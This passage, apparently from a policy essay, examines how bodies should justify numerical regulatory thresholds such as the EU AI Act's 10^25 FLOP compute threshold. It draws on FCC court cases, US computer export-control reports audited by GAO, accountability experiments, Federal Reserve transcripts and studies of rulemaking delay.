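The FCC later adopted 30 percent again, and the limit went back to court. The D.C. Circuit (2009) observed that the number of cable networks had increased fivefold since 1993 and that satellite companies, once minor competitors, now served a third of subscribers. The FCC had changed its formula twice, but the limit had stayed at 30 percent. Next TV's *Court Rejects 30% Cap* reported that the agency lost again. When an agency keeps changing its method but always arrives at the same figure, people may reasonably suspect that it chose the figure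 first.

A month before the first of those cable judgments, the same court had upheld FCC thresholds that rested on a fairly crude proxy for competition. Long-distance telephone companies had to pay local ones to connect their calls, and the FCC limited what the local companies could charge. In 1999 it decided to relax those limits where there was enough competition. Studying each market in detail would have been slow, so it looked at the share of a local company's switching buildings that contained competitors' equipment. For some services, a local company gained a little freedom once competitors had equipment in 15 percent of the buildings. For others, it gained much more once they had equipment in 65 percent of the buildings, or in buildings that brought in 85 percent of the revenue.

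The FCC had several reasons for this proxy. Installed equipment remains usable even if its owner fails, so a local company gains little by driving a competitor out. Anyone can check whether the equipment is there. The FCC also found, in the few markets it looked at, that where equipment was in about 18 percent of buildings, competitors had more than 2,000 miles of cable. It admitted that choosing thresholds was "not an exact science" and that it lacked reliable data on competitors' revenues.

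In *WorldCom, Inc. v. FCC* (2001), WorldCom, AT&T and other long-distance companies argued that equipment was a poor measure of competition and that the FCC's percentages were arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. It accepted equipment as an imperfect proxy because the measure was reasonable and easy to apply, and because the challengers could suggest only a laborious study of each market. The FCC had to explain how the threshold related to the problem and choose numbers within a "zone of reasonableness", but it didn't have to find the best threshold "with pinpoint precision".

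The FCC's proxy is the closest parallel to compute, because both are easy to check, available early and only loosely related to what regulators care about. A court accepted the FCC's explanation for its thresholds in 2001, but the FCC suspended them in 2012 after finding that they did not reflect competition accurately.

These judgments support a common rule that a body must justify a range and show how its metric serves its aim, but need not prove that its number is the best in the range. It should also disclose its main evidence and answer serious objections. The American cases bind agencies, not legislatures, and Posner allowed legislators to rely on guesswork or the toss of a coin. Gurfein wrote that agencies lack the "prerogative of obscurantism" that legislatures enjoy. EU courts ask for less detail when a measure is general. The European Parliament and the Council would therefore be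 unlikely to lose a case over the 10^25 threshold, but the rule is still a sensible test of their explanation.

### Which models a different number would cover

To apply the rule to 10^25, it helps to know which models different thresholds would cover. As a formula, the rule of thumb already applied to the 10^23 figure is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token in training. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations.

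The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

A smaller Llama 3 model has 70 billion parameters and had about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The first is nearly four times the EU threshold and the second is well below it. The table adds some other models. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's compute, and xAI hasn't published an exact figure for Grok 3, so the entries for both are outside estimates.

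| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 2 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | Several times 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

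DeepSeek-V3 shows why a law has to define its terms. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The calculation in the table uses the smaller figure because unused parameters add little computation. Using the larger figure by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

Doubling the threshold would exempt Nemotron-4 and leave GPT-4 so close to the line that outsiders couldn't be sure whether it was covered. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt every model in the table except Grok 3. If training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the threshold offsets about six months of growth, and multiplying it by ten offsets about 20 months.

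The number of models affected is growing. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 by June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. At either end of these ranges, the higher threshold would cover a little under half as many models. They also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would add only about 14 to 16 models a year, so it suits the aim of covering the most advanced models better than a fixed number does.

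These counts also affect how freely a body can choose a threshold. In 2023 there was a wide gap in training compute between GPT-4 and Falcon 180B, one of the largest downloadable models at the time, which had used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Few publicly known models fell within that gap, though Inflection-2, which its developer put at about 10^25, was an exception. A threshold of 8 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 would have covered nearly the same models as 10^25, so the negotiators had little reason to prefer one to another. Developers have since filled the gap. Moving the threshold by a factor of two now changes companies' duties, so the body needs a reason for doing it.

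### How badly compute can mislead

The difference between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is tiny compared with the errors in using compute as a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With improvements of that size, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose main training run used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would perform like a model trained with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

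Better algorithms cause a similar problem. DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading models from American companies, though its training used roughly a third as much computing as the EU threshold. A month later the company released R1, made by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 did much better at mathematics and programming, partly because it does far more computing before it answers. The EU would count the further training toward the threshold, but not the computing R1 does to answer users.

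Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully measure risk. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how well society can withstand an attack, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. None of these factors changes just because a developer uses more compute. They also mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these tasks, even larger models improved again. The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further. She questions whether compute tracks risk well and warns that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete.

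Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited purpose of an initial filter, which has to be available early and hard to manipulate. A developer can often adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but it usually can't cut training compute that easily with the same algorithms. A similar argument succeeded in the WorldCom case, where the court compared a flawed proxy with the other available measures.

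The reply is stronger when less depends on the threshold. Heim and Koessler think a crude metric should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and that stricter duties generally call for a higher threshold. The FCC likewise required competitors to have more equipment in place before it granted more freedom. The EU attaches fairly heavy duties to its 10^25 threshold, but developers' rebuttals and the Commission's power to designate smaller models can correct some mistakes. Without these ways to correct mistakes, the EU would need stronger evidence for the number.

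### What an adequate explanation would contain

An explanation that met the courts' rule would have seven parts. The table compares them with what EU institutions have published about 10^25.

| Part | What readers need to learn | What the EU has published |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Which dangers or models the threshold is for | Systemic risks from the most advanced models |
| Metric | Why compute is better than the alternatives | Compute approximates capability, but little comparison with other metrics |
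| Range | Why much lower and much higher figures would be worse | A reason against much higher figures in 2023, since they would have missed GPT-4. No reason against lower ones |
| Number | How the body chose within the range | Nothing, beyond the claim that 10^25 captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini |
| Cost of errors | What happens if the threshold is too low or too high | An admission that some smaller models may be dangerous, but no comparison of costs |
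| Weaknesses | When the metric will mislead | Better algorithms and hardware, but not the computing that a model does when answering |
| Review | What will make the body reconsider | A duty to amend "when necessary", with no date or measurable condition |

The aim and the metric are reasonably well justified. The justification for the range is incomplete, and the FCC's 40 percent limit failed on this same part. The negotiators could have filled the gap in a sentence. For example, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would have covered Falcon 180B and Google's 2022 model PaLM. If nobody had found serious dangers in such models, that was a reason to set the threshold higher.

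The cost of errors is harder, because one side of the comparison is nearly impossible to measure. Suppose that doubling the threshold released ten developers' models from the extra duties and saved €2 million on each, and that a catastrophe would cost €10 billion. The change would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points:

€20 million ÷ €10 billion = 0.002

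These figures are invented, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small, but the calculation is useful because it shows what the body has to judge. A legislator who supports the change must think that the extra duties on those ten models do very little to prevent disaster, and she can explain why. Critics can then dispute that belief, which is more productive than arguing over whether 10^25 is too round a number.

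Outsiders should be able to observe whether a review condition has been met. The body might promise to reconsider the threshold if more than 20 new models cross it in a year, since it would no longer identify only the most advanced. It might also promise to reconsider if a model with less than half the compute matches the best models above the threshold on agreed tests. DeepSeek-V3 would arguably have met that second condition within five months of the AI Act's entry into force. California's SB 53 does better on timing because it requires yearly reports, but it sets no such condition either.

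By this standard, the EU's justification for 10^25 was partial in 2023 and is weaker now. Its stated aim was to cover the most advanced models, but the threshold now covers many others too. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit raised a similar complaint about the cable limit, which had stayed the same while the market changed. This doesn't show that 10^25 is too low. The Commission could adopt the other possible aim, covering any model as capable as GPT-4, but it would have to say so.

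### When the threshold is a test result

An evaluation threshold is easier to justify in some respects. A test of whether a model can find security holes measures the feared ability directly, so the body can more easily link the metric to its aim. The test also captures improvements made after training, provided testers examine the improved model, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The number may also come from an outside standard, like the scale for X-rays in the mining case. For example, a body might set its threshold at the score of a professional with five years' experience, and would then only have to explain why it chose that professional.

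But test scores have a margin of error that compute mostly lacks. Suppose a company tests a model against xAI's limit of answering 5 percent of dangerous requests, and the model answers four out of 100. That is under the limit, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent. If the model answered 4 percent of 1,000 requests, the range would be roughly 3 to 5.4 percent, which still includes the limit. The body setting the limit therefore has to decide how many requests testers must use, and whether a doubtful result counts for or against the developer. Those decisions may matter more than whether the limit is 4, 5 or 6 percent.

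The body must also explain what the score means outside the test. If each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would succeed more often than not:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer may be of little use to a criminal. A limit of 5 percent could be very cautious or useless, depending on how many attempts people can make and what they can do with an answer. A body has to address these questions when it sets an evaluation threshold that decides whether a company may release a model, but not when it sets a compute threshold, which only selects models for further study.

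The smoked-fish company's complaint about the spores applies here too. Expert testers may spend weeks getting a dangerous answer from a model that ordinary users would find harmless, or they may stop too soon and miss what a determined attacker would find. The body should say how much effort testers must make and why that level of effort resembles the threat. It can usually do so without publishing the test questions, many of which Gurfein's exception for national security would cover.

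Disagreement with experts is also more likely to matter for a test score. A legislature can choose 10^25 over a neighbouring figure with no advice on the difference, but a panel that has studied a test may have specific reasons to say that danger begins at 60 percent. If the body chose 80 percent, then under the reasoning in Pfizer it would have to answer those reasons with evidence, or accept them and defend the extra risk.

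Finally, the body has to say when a test result expires. The compute used to train a model before release is fixed once that training ends, but developers keep adding tools to models already in use and training them further. Testing every small change would be impractical, so Heim and Koessler suggest testing improved versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new family of models. If a model scores 58 percent in January against a threshold of 60, its developer needs to know whether it must retest the model after adding a web browser in March.

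## Whether a duty to explain leads to better thresholds

A body that has to justify its threshold may choose it more carefully, or it may choose as before and put more work into the explanation. The closest precedent for AI is a series of American thresholds for exporting powerful computers. Presidents had to explain each change to Congress, and Congress's auditors then compared the explanations with the facts. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied how people in other settings act differently when they expect to account for their decisions.

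### Export thresholds for powerful computers

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because they can be used to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, and to break codes. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The threshold for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS.

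In November 1997 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. It required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and the President to justify any change in that level. As the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows, the President's report had to cover at least three points:

1. how far computers between the old level and the new one were available from other countries;
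2. all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level;
3. how those uses would affect American national security.

The report went to four congressional committees. It had to be unclassified but could include a classified supplement if necessary, much like the public summary and confidential annex described earlier. Presidents also changed the licensing threshold and used the same reports to defend it.

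The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits the government for Congress. It assessed six of these reports between 1999 and 2006, and the table shows its findings on five.

| President's report | New licensing threshold | Foreign availability | Military uses | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Covered, but with key terms undefined | Covered in general terms | Not assessed |
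| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Covered for single computers only | 22 of 172 known uses | Not assessed for any specific use |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Covered | Selected examples | Not assessed |
| December 2001 | 190,000 MTOPS | Inaccurate forecast | Little analysis | Not assessed |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | Poorly documented | Selected examples | Not assessed |

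### Reasons that the auditors couldn't test

The 1999 figure of 12,300 came from officials' forecast that by mid-2000 a new Intel chip would let manufacturers build eight-processor computers of about that power. They thought such machines would soon be too common to control. The EU has published nothing nearly as clear about how it chose 10^25.

GAO still couldn't test the argument. According to its *Export Controls* (1999), the argument depended on whether computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but neither the President's report nor the law defined these terms. The Department of Defense said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but a study it had used itself projected sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. Without a definition, nobody could say whether 200,000 was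 few enough to control. The European Commission defends its threshold with the phrase "the most advanced models", and nobody can test that defence either until somebody says roughly how many models the phrase should cover.

GAO asked the Department of Commerce to define both terms. Commerce replied that the terms required judgement, but that it would explore whether definitions would be useful.

The departments also disagreed with GAO about the third point in the law. The President's report had discussed the American military's dependence on a healthy domestic computer industry, which the departments considered the most serious security issue. GAO agreed that it was important, but the law required the report to cover what other countries might do with the faster machines.

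President Bill Clinton raised the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. By then, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains, people could link uncontrolled computers into clusters with up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Clinton's reports to Congress that year discussed clustering but did not say that clusters already exceeded the new thresholds, which GAO observed would have revealed that the control system was ineffective. The officials responsible for covering military uses had copied examples from a 1998 study because, they said, they lacked the resources for their own review.

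Commerce and Defense largely accepted GAO's criticism of the metric, but they rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the problem. When GAO asked for evidence of those studies, neither department supplied any.

### Ten companies and one server

In January 2001, ten days before he left office, Clinton tripled the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS. Westin (2001) presented GAO's assessment to a Senate committee that March in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. Clinton's report had relied on the power that foreign clusters would reach by the end of the year, so countries could buy American machines freely almost a year before they could build anything equivalent. The report also didn't mention that computers below the new threshold could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study.

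Some exports did depend on these levels. Between February 1998 and September 2000, companies gave notice of 3,764 proposed exports. Commerce told them to apply for a licence for 204 of these, and 165 of the applications did not result in a licence. Westin warned that the change would end this routine check for computers below 85,000 MTOPS.

A year later President George W. Bush announced a rise to 190,000 MTOPS. In his report to Congress, he predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to that figure, would be widely available in early 2002, and he named ten companies as their makers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing such a server in May 2002. The others had no plans to introduce one that year, or no plans to make one at all, because there was too little software and demand.

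Commerce had based its forecast on what the industry told it. The request for a higher threshold had come in a letter from a coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs. Commerce could have formally assessed foreign supply, but officials told GAO that the industry had already made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources.

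The three departments gave different replies:

- Commerce maintained that the administration had conducted a thorough review. It conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected, but thought the three points in the law were too static for such a fast-moving technology.
- Defense didn't address the findings, and said that it was reviewing computer export controls.
- The Department of State accepted that the analysis had gaps but denied that they affected the conclusion. Buyers who couldn't get a powerful server could link weaker machines, so the government had already lost control.

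State had the best argument, but Bush had given Congress a different one, as GAO pointed out. GAO also cited an October 2001 Defense study, which had found that clusters did not match the best single machines. GAO's own position was slightly awkward too, since it had said in 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective, and Commerce now quoted that passage back to it.

A bad explanation doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. The Commerce Department approved 15 of the 16 applications it received in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, so raising the threshold may have changed little in practice. But machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs, which suggests that a foreign army could have used them.

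### What the audits changed

The duty to explain exposed mistakes. Without Bush's report, the auditors would not have had the list of ten companies to contact, and the public might never have learned how weak the forecast was.

The duty to explain also helped to replace a bad metric. According to the web page for GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a panel of government and industry experts met in 2004 in response to GAO's recommendation and agreed on a simpler measure of computing power. President Bush adopted the measure in February 2006, more than five years after GAO recommended the panel.

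But the thresholds kept rising. The one for civilian buyers went from 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 to 190,000 in January 2002, about threefold a year. GAO could criticise each rise but had no power to stop it. It suggested that Congress might require presidents to comply fully with the law before changing the threshold again. The web page for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) lists that suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

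The explanations improved only a little. In GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), auditors could not tell why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over the other figures they considered, because nobody had documented the steps. Under that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer have needed a licence. Commerce insisted that the review was rigorous and rested on a reliable public ranking of the world's top 500 supercomputers. Defense replied that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too quickly.

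The Defense Department was probably right about the list, but the President didn't tell Congress so in his report, and the departments gave GAO no sign that they had asked for a change in the law. Officials had found it easier to ignore a demanding duty than to contest it. A legislature that asks an AI regulator to describe every danger from models below a threshold should expect a similar response.

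No one can say what presidents would have done without the duty, which may have led them to drop some proposals they couldn't defend. The best available comparison is with the 1996 thresholds, which predate the law. Defense had not assessed how those would affect national security, and in 1998 GAO asked it to do so. According to the web page for GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the department answered that it had "considered" security but gave no evidence that it had addressed the specific questions. The same assessment was missing from every report GAO checked after the law took effect, so the duty seems to have made no difference on that point.

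Presidents kept reporting to Congress and raising the threshold. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, mentions a report for a rise in 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) mentions another for a rise in 2016. In 2017 President Donald Trump delegated the reporting to the Secretary of Commerce, so the department that runs the controls became responsible for justifying changes to them.

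This history resembles the AI case in that the thresholds measure computing, the technology outgrows them within a few years, and companies know more about the next generation of machines than officials do. But export thresholds were raised mainly because buyers could get the same computers elsewhere, which made the controls pointless. The EU can apply its duties to any model offered in Europe, wherever it was trained. The Commission would therefore need different reasons to raise its threshold, though it would depend just as much on companies for the evidence.

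In the EU, Parliament or the Council can also veto a change to the threshold after reading the Commission's reasons, a check that the American system lacked in practice. But no EU auditor has the specific job of checking those reasons first. The AI Act's Scientific Panel could do this if it had enough time to check them with companies, for example by telephoning ten of them.

### People who expect to justify themselves

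GAO studied one government's documents, so it couldn't separate the effect of the duty from other influences. Psychologists can do that in laboratory experiments. Typically, everyone reads the same material and makes a judgement, but the researcher tells only some of them that they will have to justify it to another person.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that expecting to justify a judgement sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect, and sometimes makes bias worse. People are most likely to think hard and criticise their own ideas if they learn of the duty before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached their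 judgement than in what they concluded.

Tetlock tested the last condition in 1983 by asking people for their thoughts on controversial subjects such as capital punishment. Those who expected to explain themselves to a stranger whose views they didn't know considered more sides of the question. Those who knew the stranger was liberal or conservative mostly shifted their stated opinions in that direction and thought no more deeply than people who didn't have to explain anything.

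Timing made a similar difference in another of his experiments from that year, in which people read the evidence in a murder case. Readers usually give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who learned it only afterward did not. In a 1989 study with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, Tetlock found that people who had already committed to an opinion used the extra effort to defend it.

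The EU's negotiators did badly on these conditions. The Commission published its main explanation of 10^25 three days after the political deal, when officials already had a decision to defend. A review of the threshold would start before there was a new decision to defend, but the Commission would already know that France, Germany and the industry wanted a higher number. Knowing its audience's views would encourage the Commission to look for a number they would accept instead of an accurate one.

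Expecting to justify a judgement can also make people worse at ignoring irrelevant facts. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from how many hours they studied. Adding useless details about a student made people rely less on the hours, especially if they had to justify their predictions. Perhaps they felt a good explanation should mention everything. Agency officials who have to answer hundreds of public comments may feel the same pressure.

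Their 1994 experiment is closer to regulation. Participants played officials deciding whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. They were more reluctant to accept the risk if the drug was not already on the market. Having to justify the decision strengthened this preference for the status quo, and made them more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. This suggests that a duty to explain might make officials reluctant to change an old AI threshold, because anyone harmed after a change could blame them.

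Even privately searching for reasons can distort a judgement. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. This supports Nguyen's worry about experts whose skill is hard to put into words. But the students were not experts, and setting a threshold, unlike rating jam, involves estimates and forecasts that people normally write down anyway.

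In later experiments, Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Some had to justify their method, while others knew that only their accuracy would count. Having to justify the method helped when each clue added to the total, but not when the clues interacted. Predicting the danger of an AI model seems more like the second kind of problem, because a given amount of compute may be harmless in one model and worrying in another, depending on its data, tools and users.

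Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test, in which more than a thousand people forecast world events over ten months. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the group that wasn't held accountable. People accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others, and people accountable for both showed some of each benefit.

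This is probably the most useful of the experiments for threshold-setting bodies, because the forecasters worked under real uncertainty for months. A threshold produces no clear score, but a body could include forecasts in its explanation, such as how many models will pass the threshold next year, or how soon a model with half the compute will match today's best. Others could then check the forecasts. Bush's claim about the Itanium servers, though the weakest part of his case for 190,000 MTOPS, was also the easiest to prove wrong.

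Most of the other experiments involved individuals, often students, who made quick decisions with little at stake. A regulator has colleagues, lawyers and months to prepare, and may have someone who took no part in the decision write the explanation. The experiments show that the design of a duty to explain can matter more than whether there is one, but not how large the effect would be on a regulator.

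### The Federal Reserve before and after publication

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied real experts, the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, but most members assumed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, including future ones, about five years after each meeting. The researchers could therefore compare how members spoke when they thought their words were private with how they spoke when they knew the public would one day read them.

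They used transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan and a statistical method that grouped words that tend to appear together into 40 topics. This let them measure what each member talked about and how much one member's choice of topics influenced the others.

The researchers compared newer members with experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while changes in the economy should affect everybody at the meeting in much the same way. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because much else changed in those years. In February 1994, for example, the committee began to announce its interest-rate decisions immediately.

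Hansen and colleagues found good and bad effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newcomers brought up more topics and used more figures, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. When it turned to setting interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth. The researchers call the first effect discipline and the second conformity, and they think discipline was stronger overall because newcomers' remarks had more influence on what Greenspan and the other members said later.

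Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) had studied the same change and were more worried by it, because they found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals during meetings after 1993. This doesn't contradict the later study, since members can be better prepared and still challenge the chairman less. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether poor preparation or a lack of dissent harms a committee more.

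Both studies measured what members said. Because members can prepare their remarks well and still argue for a bad decision, neither study shows that publication led to better interest rates.

The Federal Reserve study applies most closely to an AI expert panel that publishes full records of its meetings. With such records, newer members of the EU's Scientific Panel might read more test reports beforehand but hesitate to tell a famous colleague that the 10^25 threshold was a mistake. A duty to publish only a statement of reasons would let members argue in private, which should reduce conformity. But it may also give each member less reason to prepare, because readers couldn't tell who had contributed what. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

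The FOMC also makes much the same kind of decision about eight times a year, and its members can soon check their forecasts against new economic data. A panel that revises an AI threshold once a year would have far less practice, and its members might leave before anyone learned whether they had been right.

### Whether explaining makes rules slower

A duty to explain could improve individual decisions but still do harm if it delayed later ones. American lawyers call this ossification. In an influential 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that courts had demanded such full explanations from agencies that rulemaking had become slow and rigid. Agencies wrote ever longer documents to protect themselves against lawsuits, avoided making new rules, and kept old ones that no longer made sense.

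When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started work in 1971, it was allowed to adopt existing numerical limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals without justifying each one. In 1989 it tried to update the list by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. Three years later a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the old level posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. The 1971 limits came back into force, and most still apply.

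The old numbers survived because they were already in force, even though OSHA had explained them less than the new ones. The EU threshold has a similar advantage, since the Commission has to give reasons only for replacing it.

OSHA's other standards have been slow too. GAO examined 58 that the agency issued between 1981 and 2010, and found in 2012 that they had taken more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. With fourfold yearly growth, the largest training runs grow about 16,000-fold in seven years:

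4^7 = 16,384

A compute threshold that took that long to revise would be useless well before the revision was ready. But writing down reasons was only part of OSHA's work, and officials and experts gave GAO several explanations for the delays, including changes in priorities and the heavy burden of proof that courts place on the agency.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee thought that stories like OSHA's might be unrepresentative. In *Is Federal Rule-making "Ossified"?* (2010), they analysed rules from many federal agencies between the early 1980s and the mid-2000s and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. Agencies still issued many rules, and relatively quickly. Extra procedures even seemed to speed up some rules at first, though this effect faded, and might reverse, as a proposal got older. The early speed-up may occur because agencies prepare better before making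 a proposal they will have to defend.

Their second test, published in 2012, covered the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. Courts began to demand fuller explanations partway through that period, so any slowdown those demands caused should show up in it. They again found little sign of a serious problem.

Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Department of the Interior mostly makes minor rules that nobody fights over, whereas ossification affects the important ones. An AI threshold would be important, since companies with a great deal of money at stake will examine every sentence of the explanation. Studies of completed rules also leave out any that an agency never attempted because it expected to lose in court.

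Both sides may be right about the rules they have in mind. Most rules move at a reasonable speed, while a few controversial ones take years. The combination of a demanding standard and an opponent who can go to court seems to slow the controversial ones. The export thresholds had the demanding standard but no such opponent. Presidents revised them seven times between 1993 and January 2002, five of them after Congress imposed the duty to explain, and the auditors' complaints did not delay the revisions. But this also meant that the complaints did little to improve the thresholds.

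The EU's procedure for changing its threshold falls in between. Public comment and scrutiny by Parliament and the Council take about four to seven months in total. At the same fourfold rate, the largest runs grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 in that time, which is a manageable delay. Preparing the proposal could take much longer, but the duty to give reasons probably isn't the main obstacle. The Commission had the Joint Research Centre's studies in October 2025 but had not changed the threshold more than a year later.

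One way to limit delay is to require an explanation at fixed intervals whether or not the threshold changes, as California requires of its Department of Technology. Keeping an old number then takes about as much writing as replacing it. Another way is to explain a formula once and let it set the threshold. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, for example, would need a new explanation only when someone wanted to change the formula. But a developer planning a model couldn't be sure whether the rules would apply, because that would depend on how large a model its competitors had trained by then.

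## Whether published reasons make decisions more acceptable

Explaining a threshold might make people more willing to accept it, even if doing so does not improve the threshold. Developers above the EU's 10^25 threshold must comply whether or not they accept it, but those who do are presumably less likely to sue, lobby or build models that fall just below it. An OECD paper, *Perceived fairness and regulatory policy*, argues that people are more likely to accept regulatory decisions and comply with them when they feel that officials treat them fairly. It lists three things that make people feel this way: a chance to speak, respect, and explanations.

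### Deserving acceptance and getting it

The claim that reasons make a decision legitimate is usually a moral one, which no survey can test. Social scientists also use "legitimate" in a sense that goes back to Max Weber. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) defines perceived legitimacy as the public's belief that the decision-makers have the right to decide and that people should accept what they decide. Researchers can measure that belief with surveys.

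Writers on AI sometimes conflate whether a decision is legitimate with whether people see it as legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity "a legitimacy defect" and says that reasons ordinary people understand should rank alongside accuracy and safety. It cites both Lazar's philosophy and the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on what people perceive as legitimate. Lazar and Tyler may both be right, but neither's work is evidence for the other's.

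Public acceptance doesn't establish that a threshold is sound or that its explanation is honest. A regulator could satisfy people with an eloquent justification for a threshold it copied from a lobbyist's email, and could anger them by honestly explaining a sound one. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that a fall in perceived legitimacy can even be welcome, for instance when openness exposes corruption.

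### Publishing the reasons or the debate

Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues in Gothenburg mostly use vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story and the researchers randomly vary some of its details. In one, Swedish upper secondary students read about a school conference where teachers, student representatives and the principal set rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. There were five versions:

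- The conference met in private and announced only its decisions.
- It met in private and explained its reasons afterwards.
- It explained its reasons, and students could also watch the meeting by webcam.
- The webcam version came with an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and were willing to change their minds.
- The webcam version came with an extract in which they bargained, with demands and threats.

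The students then rated how fair the procedure was, and they rated the bare announcement lowest. The private meeting with reasons did about as well as the webcam without an extract and the webcam with bargaining. Only the respectful debate did better. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a paper on the same experiment, concludes that people who decide behind closed doors can gain acceptance just by explaining themselves carefully afterwards.

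This suits the compromise in which an AI panel argues in private and publishes its reasons. When television cameras came into the EU's Council of Ministers, the ministers began to hold much longer private lunches before the meetings. De Fine Licht and Naurin quote Margot Wallström, then a European commissioner, as saying "We are gaining weight". A camera in the room where negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold might also have missed the real negotiation. If it had captured it, viewers would probably have seen something closer to the bargaining version.

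### When openness backfires

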